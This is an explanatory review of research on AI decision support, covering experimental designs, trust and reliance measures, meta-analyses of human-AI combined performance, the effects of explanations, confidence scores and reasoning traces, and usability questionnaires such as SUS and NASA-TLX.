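# AI-Assisted Decisions: What Studies of Transparency, Usability and Trust Find, and What They Leave Out

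## How studies test AI advice

AI decision support is software that gives a person advice or information and leaves the final decision to them. Doctors use it to read scans, loan officers get risk scores from it, and many people now ask a chatbot about money or health before deciding. Institutions often prefer this arrangement to full automation where mistakes have serious consequences. Most of the research comes from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, with contributions from psychology, medicine and management. Researchers usually ask whether people understand the system, find it easy to use and trust it, and whether their decisions improve. Most studies are experiments made up of decision trials. In each trial, a participant sees the facts of a single case, usually sees AI advice, and decides.

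### One trial from start to finish

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed the choices of 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions online. Each trial begins with a short scenario, such as choosing a credit card, and four or five options. Two of the options are good by established financial principles and the rest are clearly worse, but participants are not told this. They pick one and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They then see a message typed out as a chatbot would, with some financial reasoning followed by a recommendation. The scenario returns with their first choice already filled in, and they keep it or change it. They also rate their confidence in the recommendation. They never learn whether they or the AI was right. After eight trials, which take about fifteen minutes, they fill in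 a questionnaire that includes three items on how mentally demanding the work felt.

One study tested what happens when an AI sometimes withholds advice. One group got advice on all eight trials, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of them. Both groups got advice on the last two trials, where the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option. Participants who rated their own financial skill highly switched 38.2% of the time after constant advice and 53.3% after selective advice. For everyone else, the rates were 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop too small to tell from chance.

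These percentages show how often participants switched to the program's recommendation, but not whether switching improved their decisions. On the last two trials, the program always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. Someone who had started with the other good option could therefore accept the advice and end up no better off. And because the advice was right every time, a participant who followed it blindly would have looked like an ideal user. Whether an experiment can measure if advice improves decisions depends on its design.

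### Choices that shape the results

Wolczynski and colleagues asked participants for an answer before showing them any advice, which researchers call the sequential order. In the concurrent order, participants see the case and the advice together and answer once. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that measure whether people follow advice when they should. Twenty used the sequential order and four used the concurrent order, including some that used both. Researchers prefer the sequential order because it records what participants thought before they saw the advice. When a participant's final answer matches the AI's wrong answer, researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice misled the participant or the participant would have made the mistake anyway.

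But asking people for a first answer also changes the behaviour under study. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 100 papers, treats it as an intervention in itself, because it makes people work on the case before they can rely on the machine. Many real systems show the advice from the start, so trials that ask for a first answer may well understate how much people depend on the advice in those systems. People can still be swayed after giving a first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue, made their own assessment and then saw the program's. On average they moved about halfway towards the program's assessment, and its influence was stronger under time pressure.

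Seven of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated systems instead of real AI. In this approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, researchers write the advice themselves and present it as a machine's. This lets them control exactly how often the advice is wrong and in what way, which they can't do with a real model. But invented errors may not resemble real ones, and people may find them easier or harder to catch. The finance experiment was partly simulated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, wrote explanations in advance for every choice a participant might make, and the researchers' script determined which one appeared.

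In 20 of the 22 papers, the participants were novices, typically crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. Lai and colleagues found much the same in earlier studies, where many tasks came from medicine or criminal justice but doctors and judges seldom took part. A crowdworker who guesses whether a defendant will reoffend has no training in the task and nothing at stake in the answer. Even the "experts" in the finance experiment were the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest.

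Some measures also require known correct answers. Over-reliance means following wrong advice and under-reliance means rejecting right advice, so measuring either requires knowing which advice was right. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with advice from several AIs at once, used 50 test items with known answers, so it could report how accurate people's first and final answers were as well as how often they switched. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used a question with no known correct answer. Participants said whether they would approve a budget, an assistant argued that it was too high, and the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant. That is a fair measure of influence, but it can't show whether the influence did any good. Many decisions outside the laboratory also have no known correct answer.

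When a task has an answer key, the source of the answers also matters. Lai and colleagues separate tasks whose answers come from human judgement, such as whether a photograph shows a train, from tasks whose answers come from events in the world, such as whether a borrower repays. Researchers favour the second kind because people have more to gain from help with them. On some of these tasks, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, unaided people do little better than guessing. The preference is sensible, but it means that many of the tasks studied are ones on which the AI is more accurate than people, and this greatly affects the averages.

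### What researchers measure

The four terms that run through this literature overlap in everyday speech, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Transparency is how much a system shows about how it works, why it gave an output or how certain that output is. Because it is a property of the system, experimenters usually vary it, for example by giving explanations to one group but not another. They then measure how well people understand the AI, either by asking them or by having them predict its output on new cases. The two measures can give different results, since people sometimes feel they understand a model whose output they cannot predict.

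Usability is how effectively and efficiently people can do a task with a system, and how satisfied they are with it. Studies usually measure it by the accuracy of decisions, the time they take, and questionnaire answers about satisfaction, frustration or ease of use. Accuracy is also the main outcome of most experiments.

Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers measure it mainly by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice, whatever the person's attitude to it. Researchers measure it by counting how often people agree with the advice or switch to it. A hurried clerk may rely on a system she distrusts because she has no time to check its advice. Workload, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance independently of trust. Most designers hope for appropriate reliance, in which people follow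 advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

Lai and colleagues divided the measures used in these studies into measures of the decision and measures of the AI. Within each group, they separated what people report (subjective) from what researchers observe (objective). These categories are still in use, although their searches covered conferences from 2018 to 2021, before chatbots became widespread. More of the papers they found used simple statistical models than deep neural networks.

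| Object of the measure | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Decision: quality | Confidence in the decision, self-rated accuracy | Accuracy, error rates |
| Decision: speed | None in the papers surveyed | Time on the task, number of cases done |
| Decision: satisfaction and effort | Satisfaction, frustration, mental demand | Length of written feedback (one paper) |
| AI: understanding | Self-rated understanding | Predicting the model's output, spotting its errors |
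| AI: trust and reliance | Self-reported trust, willingness to use | Agreement, switching, over- and under-reliance |
| AI: fairness | Perceived fairness | Bias in the decisions people make |
| AI: satisfaction and usability | Helpfulness, ease of use | Time spent with the system (one paper) |

In its row for trust and reliance, the table follows many of the surveyed papers in treating reliance as the objective measure of trust, although Lai and colleagues warn that trust, an attitude, is different from reliance, a behaviour. They also criticised the field's dependence on isolated trials. Most of the objective measures in the table record how a trial ended or how long it took, and few record what the person did during it.

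### Better than what?

When advice improves people's decisions, the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. An experiment can measure the performance of the person alone, the AI alone, and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it human augmentation when the combination beats the person alone, and human-AI synergy only when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

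An experiment by Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues cite as an example, shows how much these can differ. The researchers changed the task but kept the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI the same.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

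With hotel reviews, AI advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone scored four points higher than people who had its advice. A paper that compared only people with and without advice would have reported a success. With bird images, people with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

Comparing a person and an AI working together with the better of the two alone is the tougher test, but it isn't always the relevant one. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, the AI can't be used alone, so the relevant comparison is with the unaided person. A person may also be worth keeping to guard against rare, very serious errors that an average hides. And studies pick the better of the two in hindsight, whereas an organisation has to find out which is stronger before it can use that one alone. Still, anyone who argues for combining them on grounds of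 accuracy should want to know whether either would have done better alone.

### Pooling the experiments

One experiment might score accuracy in percent and the next might score error in dollars. To average them, researchers convert each result into a standardised effect size, a difference expressed in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.) Vaccaro and colleagues use a version called Hedges' g:

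g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that offsets a tendency to overstate effects in small samples. A positive g favours the combination and a negative one favours the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Leaving J aside, if the combination scores four points below the baseline and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is −0.4. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same difference gives a g of −0.2. Because g measures a difference relative to the variation among participants, it does not show how much the difference matters to a patient or a borrower.

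Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. When an interval excludes zero, chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the effect. The interval around a pooled average describes uncertainty about that average, and the results of individual experiments can fall far outside it.

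Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well the person alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. These experiments yielded 370 effects. The combination did better than the person alone (g = 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the two (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second figure doesn't quite show that adding a human to an AI makes results worse, though people often quote it that way. It compares the combination with whichever partner was stronger, which wasn't always the AI. When the comparison was with the AI alone in every experiment, the effect was 0.30 (interval −0.03 to 0.62), so its direction is uncertain.

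The synergy effects also varied widely around the average, and about 98% of that variation came from something other than sampling error. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks that measured accuracy, 140 were positive, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either did alone.

The type of task accounts for some of the difference. Decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, showed a loss, with an effect of −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the business school's announcement of the study, lists examples such as classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical conditions. Creation tasks, such as writing or making images, had an effect of 0.19, but that figure was based on only 34 effects and its interval included zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was still statistically significant.

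A stronger predictor was whether the person or the AI did better alone. When the person was stronger, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. The arithmetic of questions with two possible answers supports this. Overruling the AI on such a question helps only when the AI is wrong, so it raises accuracy overall only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the cases where it was overruled. If the AI is right 73% of the time, a person who overrules it at random will be wrong in about 73% of those cases, so she must be much better than random at spotting its errors to break even. The AI was the stronger partner in 249 of the 370 effects, so the negative average partly reflects the tasks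 that researchers chose.

The same caution applies to an encouraging trend. The synergy estimate rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. In that time, the gain over the person alone grew only from 0.64 to 0.81, while the comparison with the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.67. Designers may have learned to combine people and machines better, but most of the change was in the comparison with the AI alone, which suggests that the AIs in the later experiments had less of a lead over the people they advised.

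Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a review for which AI agents find and screen studies and update the results, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier set. As of October 2026 it held 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This is nearly the same pattern as in the earlier experiments, even though the AI systems are much more capable.

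The estimated loss against the AI alone rests on only 171 effects from 54 experiments, and it shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 when outliers are left out. The gain over the person alone rests on far more data, but smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. Automating the review may also have introduced errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, and an auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it rechecked. Because the review includes only peer-reviewed work, its experiments will also tend to involve older models than the ones people now use. If newer models have a larger lead over the people they advise, the review's comparison of cases where the AI was stronger with cases where the person was stronger suggests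 larger losses against the AI alone, unless people have become better at spotting its errors.

The two reviews differ on whether explanations are associated with larger gains over the person alone. In the 2024 analysis, the gain was 0.62 when the AI explained its output and 0.65 when it didn't, which was not a detectable difference. In the newer experiments, gains were larger with explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as something to investigate further, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in unrelated ways.

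## Transparency: explanations, confidence scores and reasoning traces

Researchers have tested many times whether explanations help people use AI advice well, and have found that explanations usually add far less than the advice itself does. Designers often begin by showing a reason for the advice, a confidence score or several paragraphs of the system's reasoning, because a person who can see why a program recommends something should be better able to notice when it is wrong.

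### One loan application, shown six ways

Suppose a woman applies for a $150,000 loan over 30 years. She earns $4,000 a month, and her record shows a missed repayment. A program recommends that the loan officer reject her application. The applicant is invented, but most of the displays below follow those in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), which reports an experiment with 288 people.

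| Form | What the loan officer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Reject, 72% confident" | The share of the model's internal votes that favour rejection |
| Feature attribution | A bar for each fact: the missed repayment counts heavily towards rejection, the income counts somewhat towards approval | Software that measures how the output shifts as it adds or removes each fact |
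| Counterfactual | "With a loan of $110,000, the program would recommend approval" | A search for changes that flip the recommendation |
| Similar examples | The three past applications closest to this one, two of which the program rejects | A search of the data that trained the program |
| Rule | "If there is a missed repayment and the loan is above $120,000, reject" | A search for conditions under which the program nearly always gives the same output |
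| Reasoning trace | "Repayments of about $1,000 a month would take a quarter of her income, which is manageable, but the missed repayment suggests…" | Text that a language model generates before or beside its answer |

Researchers have studied feature attribution most. A common method, SHAP, divides up the gap between the program's output for this applicant and its average output:

output for this applicant = average output + sum of the contributions of all the facts

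If the program gives the average applicant a 30% chance of rejection and this applicant 72%, the contributions must add up to 42 percentage points. They might be +45 for the missed repayment, +12 for the size of the loan and −15 for the income. SHAP calculates each figure by averaging how much the output changes when that fact is added to different combinations of the others. These figures describe only how the program behaves. The +45 doesn't mean that people who miss a repayment are 45 points more likely to default, and the program may have given the missed repayment too much or too little weight.

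A language model writes its reasoning trace the same way it writes any other text. Software computes the other displays by probing the model, searching its data or counting its votes, so although they are often approximations, they at least start from the model's behaviour. *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which the written reasoning did not match the computation behind the answer. It therefore treats a trace as text made for the user to read, and separates the trace's effect on the user from its accuracy.

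### How an explanation is supposed to help

Suppose the missed repayment belongs to another customer with the same name. An attribution chart could help the loan officer correct the decision, but only if she reads the chart, understands that the recommendation depends on one entry, notices that the entry is wrong, and changes the decision. If she has an 80% chance of completing each of these four steps once she has completed the earlier ones, she will correct the error only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

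Any of the steps can fail. Busy people skip long explanations, and one participant in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues complained that the responses were "so incredibly long". A reader may also misunderstand a chart, for instance by taking its bars as facts about borrowers. Detecting an error is probably the hardest step, because an explanation shows which factors the program used but not whether it should have used them, and the officer needs some knowledge of her own to judge that. When there are more than two options, an officer who knows the advice is wrong still has to find the right answer.

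Explanations can also work more directly, by persuading readers to follow the advice. This raises accuracy when the advice is right, even if nobody catches an error, and lowers it when the advice is wrong but the reasons sound just as convincing. So a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that people went through the four steps.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people to predict a program's output tests their understanding more strictly than asking whether they understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used the prediction test in an early series of four experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*.

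Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw the weights while others did not. Every version gave the same predictions for the same apartments, so only the presentation could affect the results.

People predicted the model's output best when they could see the weights of the two-feature version, so by a fairly demanding standard they understood it. But they followed its advice no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature black box, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

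The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected these errors less than people with a black box did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from the odd apartment. When a later experiment added a note pointing out the strange layout, the difference essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better in an experiment that had them estimate prices before they saw the model. Transparency had improved people's understanding of the model but hurt their detection of its errors, so the first is not a reliable sign of the second.

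Self-ratings can mislead too. Participants in Cau and Spano's loan experiment rated counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, yet accuracy did not differ detectably between any two of the six groups, including one that had no AI. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), a study of income predictions, asked people how confident they were that they knew how the AI made its suggestions. Their answers were about the same whatever the AI had shown them, although people made better decisions with some displays than with others.

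### Confidence scores

A confidence score lets a loan officer decide whether to look harder at a case without working out how the program reached its answer. The score is useful if it is calibrated, meaning that the program is right in about 72% of the cases where it reports 72% confidence.

People respond to confidence scores. In Cau and Spano's experiment, the odds that a participant agreed with the program were more than three times as high when its confidence was high, and participants rated those cases as easier. But the program was right on only two of the four high-confidence cases, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. The screen also gave the program's accuracy as 83%, a figure from test data, but it was right on only five of the eight cases participants saw. An early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), which Cau and Spano summarise, likewise found that participants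 followed more confident predictions more often, but found no evidence that people's accuracy improved.

Behzad and colleagues had a more encouraging result. Their 272 participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, and most had help from an AI that was right on 32 of them. The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that its confidence was suitably low on half and misleadingly high on the other half. People without AI averaged 78.0% accuracy, and people who saw only its recommendation averaged 79.0%. People who also saw its confidence averaged 82.5%, a statistically significant gain over people without AI. Those shown the AI's accuracy on similar cases did about as well, at 81.5%.

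Compared with people who saw only a recommendation, people who also saw confidence scores were more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and less likely to follow it when the AI's confidence was low. The scores seem to have helped overall, even though confidence was low for only half of the errors. But the researchers set that fraction, and in a real system the benefit would depend on how many errors come with low confidence.

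### What an explanation adds to the advice

Most AI advice that comes with an explanation also comes with a recommendation, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of the other. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI stands for explainable AI), pooled 33 studies from 27 articles to compare explained AI with both no AI and the same kind of advice without an explanation. The effects are standardised, on the same scale that Vaccaro and colleagues used.

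| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, feature attribution only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
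| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

An effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations has about a 52.5% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen person without them, where 50% would mean no difference. For the effect of 0.52 between explained AI and no AI, the person with explained AI has about a 64% chance of scoring higher. Both figures assume that scores in the two groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The formula is Φ(g ÷ √2), where g is the effect and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, explanations add about 1.4 points, or one or two more correct decisions in every hundred.

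Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study for flaws that could distort its result, such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after the fact. Explanations seemed to help more in studies with a higher risk of such flaws. In the 17 low-risk studies, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. This makes a large average benefit unlikely, but it doesn't prove that explanations have no effect, since the interval for those studies still includes 0.09.

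The type of explanation made no significant difference (p = .49). Only feature attribution had an interval that excluded zero, but it also had the narrowest interval. The intervals for counterfactuals and similar examples were wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm.

Haag suggests that explanations help when their form suits the task, so averaging the results hides the difference between good and bad fits. This is plausible, but the pooled data give it little support. Sampling error could not account for about half of the variation between results. When Haag removed five unusual estimates, that share fell to 15% and the average effect barely moved, to 0.10. Most of the studies apparently found a similarly small effect, with a few exceptions.

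The analysis covers only accuracy on tasks with right and wrong answers, and it leaves out studies in which people predict the model's output. Some of the "unexplained" systems also showed a confidence score, so explanations weren't always compared with a recommendation alone.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately in the same people. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a short text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected the output. Accuracy rose from 37.0% alone to 49.8% after the students saw the AI's answer. The explanation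 made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

The students saw an explanation only after they had chosen twice, which may have reduced its effect, since someone who has just decided against the AI may not want to reconsider. A study of 27 people can also miss a small benefit. But Cohen and colleagues then showed everything at once to a new set of 100 people and got much the same result. People without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the researchers could not detect a difference between a bare answer, a written explanation, a heatmap and a set of probabilities.

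### When reasons make wrong advice easier to accept

If explanations persuade people to follow advice, they should do the most harm when the advice is often wrong. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with such advice. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with a model's advice. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers corrupted some of its input to make half of its advice in the experiment wrong. About half of the participants also saw SHAP explanations.

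On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one (a positive consultation) 0.60 times, and from a right answer to the AI's wrong one (a negative consultation) nearly 1.00 times. Across the whole sample, the advice therefore lowered scores by about 0.4 correct answers out of twelve.

They also asked participants how transparent and competent the AI had seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. In their statistical model, perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer wrong switches (−0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible, and both views were associated with more wrong switches. These indirect paths were +0.211 through competence and +0.217 through responsibility, which brings the total effect to +0.173. On this account, seeing the reasons helps people catch errors, but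 seeing the AI as more competent and responsible more than cancels that benefit.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this account than it first appears. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but they could not randomly assign the impression of transparency, which participants reported after the last car. Participants who had followed the AI all along might well have described it afterwards as clear and competent, which would produce the same pattern. Only the comparison between people with and without explanations was randomised. In that comparison, the correlation with wrong switches was 0.105, which is too small to tell from chance in a sample of 200.

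### Reasoning in words

The clearest exception to the small average comes from verbal problems. In their third experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly. Students who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, and students who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0%. With explanations by human experts, taken from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, the score was 55.5%. With explanations by the language model, it was 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues cite the same 2021 study as evidence that people with AI often fail to beat the stronger of the two working alone.

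Because the AI was right on 60% of the questions, each group's accuracy splits into two parts:

accuracy = 0.6 × (share of right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (share of wrong answers corrected)

When students saw only the model's answers, they accepted 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. When they also saw its explanations, they accepted 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. This raised overall accuracy by 24 points, 16 from accepting good advice more often and 8 from catching bad advice more often. The explanations seem to have both persuaded students and helped them detect errors, and in this case, unusually, both effects improved accuracy.

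A verbal argument may be easier to check against a verbal problem. A reader can follow it line by line and see where it goes wrong, which is harder when a paragraph describes a pattern of shapes. However, each group had only 20 students, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

Fernandes and colleagues ran a much larger test with the same kind of problem. Their 559 participants answered ten LSAT-style questions with a chatbot that was right on five, and they had to consult it at least once per question. One group saw only the chatbot's final answer, another saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace, with the answer hidden behind a button.

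| Average per participant | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 78.5 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

The researchers had predicted that both summarized and full reasoning traces would raise accuracy. Summaries made no detectable difference, and people with full traces solved fewer questions than either other group. Both kinds of trace raised trust. Ratings of usability and workload did not differ detectably between groups, even though the group with full traces did worse. Every group overestimated its score by roughly two questions, and the group with full traces did so most, because its members thought they had done as well as everyone else.

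The experiment can't separate the effect of full traces from the effects of two other differences between the groups, the model and the button. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose full reasoning isn't visible, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still write differently and make their errors in different ways. The researchers doubt that the button caused the loss, because they meant it to encourage people to think before they saw the answer.

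The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is easier to interpret because GPT-5 produced both. The summary made people trust the system more but did not change their accuracy. The groups were large enough that a true gain in accuracy of more than about a quarter of a question is unlikely.

That is hard to reconcile with the 24 points that Cohen and colleagues found. Their explanations may have suited the purpose better because they were written to justify an answer, whereas reasoning summaries condense how a model reached one. The explanations may also have helped some students understand the questions, since Cohen and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists in Israel and did not test anyone's English, while nearly all participants in the larger study were native English speakers. Or the smaller study may have overstated the effect, as small studies that find large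 effects often do. The larger study deserves more weight on what reasoning summaries do in a chatbot.

How people used the text probably matters too. When Fernandes and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot, about 21% of those with full traces and 29% of those with summaries said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's. Many of the others took the answer as given or followed the trace through the problem, so they relied on the model's reasoning instead of using the text to check it.

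### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

People other than the loan officer may also want an explanation. The woman whose application failed needs to know that a missed repayment decided it, because only she is likely to recognise that the repayment isn't hers. If the record is correct, she may want to know what would change the outcome. Her bank's auditors may want to check whether the program uses facts it shouldn't. These are arguments for accountability, which means that someone can be made to answer for a decision, and contestability, which means that the person affected can challenge it. They also have some legal force. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point to the European Union's data protection regulation, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions.

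An effect of 0.09 on decision-makers' accuracy has little bearing on whether a bank owes an applicant an explanation. The bank could owe one even if it never made loan officers more accurate. But the argument does require the explanation to describe the program accurately. A loan officer may lose nothing by ignoring a misleading chart, while an applicant who relies on it could spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

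Some forms of explanation meet that standard more easily than others. Anyone with access to the program can check a counterfactual by entering the smaller loan and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A counterfactual may therefore be the most useful explanation to give an applicant, even though loan officers find it hard to understand. A reasoning trace is much harder to check, and a fluent one could lead her to argue against reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

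Showing reasons can also conflict with keeping someone answerable. In the car experiment, people who found the AI more transparent also tended to hold it more responsible for the outcome. If loan officers react the same way, a bank that adds explanations to improve accountability could make its staff feel less accountable for what they sign. Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change they make to follow the AI, though their experiment didn't test either measure.

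## Usability: what questionnaires and task times measure

A loan officer with forty applications to review will read an explanation only if it is quick to find and easy to follow. Usability research examines how easy AI advice is to use by measuring effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction.

Few studies give equal weight to effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Lai and colleagues found that experiments on AI advice focus on effectiveness, mostly measured as accuracy, and less on efficiency and satisfaction. Tests of working products often focus on satisfaction, because a team can collect ratings from a handful of users in an afternoon, while measuring accuracy requires cases with known answers. Summaries of the research can therefore mix different kinds of success. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) counted positive findings in 121 of 140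 studies, but a finding could be positive because people performed better, worked faster or simply accepted the system.

### The questionnaires

The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements, which people answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as "I found the system unnecessarily complex". The scoring reverses the unfavourable items and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100:

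SUS score = 2.5 × (sum of [answer − 1] over odd items + sum of [5 − answer] over even items)

Someone who answers 4 to every odd item and 2 to every even item gets three points on each of the ten, for a score of 75 (30 × 2.5). Someone who answers 5 to everything, perhaps without reading, gets four points on each odd item and none on the even ones, for a score of 50. Because the items alternate between positive and negative wording, people who agree with everything don't get a high score.

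A score of 75 isn't a percentage, and researchers usually treat 68 as average. *An Intelligent Trial Eligibility Screening Tool Using Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites earlier research in which systems that people called "poor", "OK" and "good" had average scores of 35.7, 50.9 and 71.4. The items cover topics such as complexity, consistency, the need for technical help and the user's confidence, but none covers whether the user's decisions were right.

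The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how hard the work felt. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100, and in the simplest version the workload score is the average of the six. *Usability and feasibility of the longitudinal implementation strategy tracking system* explains that the performance rating is also a self-assessment. On the standard form, a low performance rating means success, so a loan officer who is wrong but sure she did well has a lower workload score than one who is right but has doubts, if their other ratings are the same.

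Researchers use technology-acceptance questionnaires to predict whether people will take up a system. The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) bases this prediction on whether people believe the system is useful and easy to use. The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT) adds social influence, such as pressure from colleagues, and practical conditions, such as training and technical support. *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of Dutch general practitioners and their assistants based on UTAUT. The survey included statements such as "I trusted the outputs provided by the system" and "Using the system improved patient outcomes," and the answers to both record only the respondent's opinion.

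### Recent scores

Recent tools for clinicians have mostly scored well. In *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system for dermatology* (2025), physicians in Martinique gave a tool for skin conditions an SUS score of 87.7, and 96% of the 64 respondents were satisfied with it. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), ten physicians scored a system based on language models at 76.8. They adopted 74% of its 400 suggestions, modified 24% and rejected seven. For medication, they adopted only 32% and modified 62%. These rates show how willingly physicians used the suggestions, but not whether they were right to use them.

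Nanthakumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Design and formative usability evaluation of a prototype integrated digital health platform*, tested an AI health coach on ten healthy volunteers. The average SUS score was 76.1 and the average workload 26.7. The volunteers completed the main tasks with a facilitator present, and the researchers still saw a few critical breakdowns, so a good score doesn't mean people could have managed alone. The score is also uncertain because the sample is so small. With a standard deviation of 15, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65 to 87, which includes the usual average of 68.

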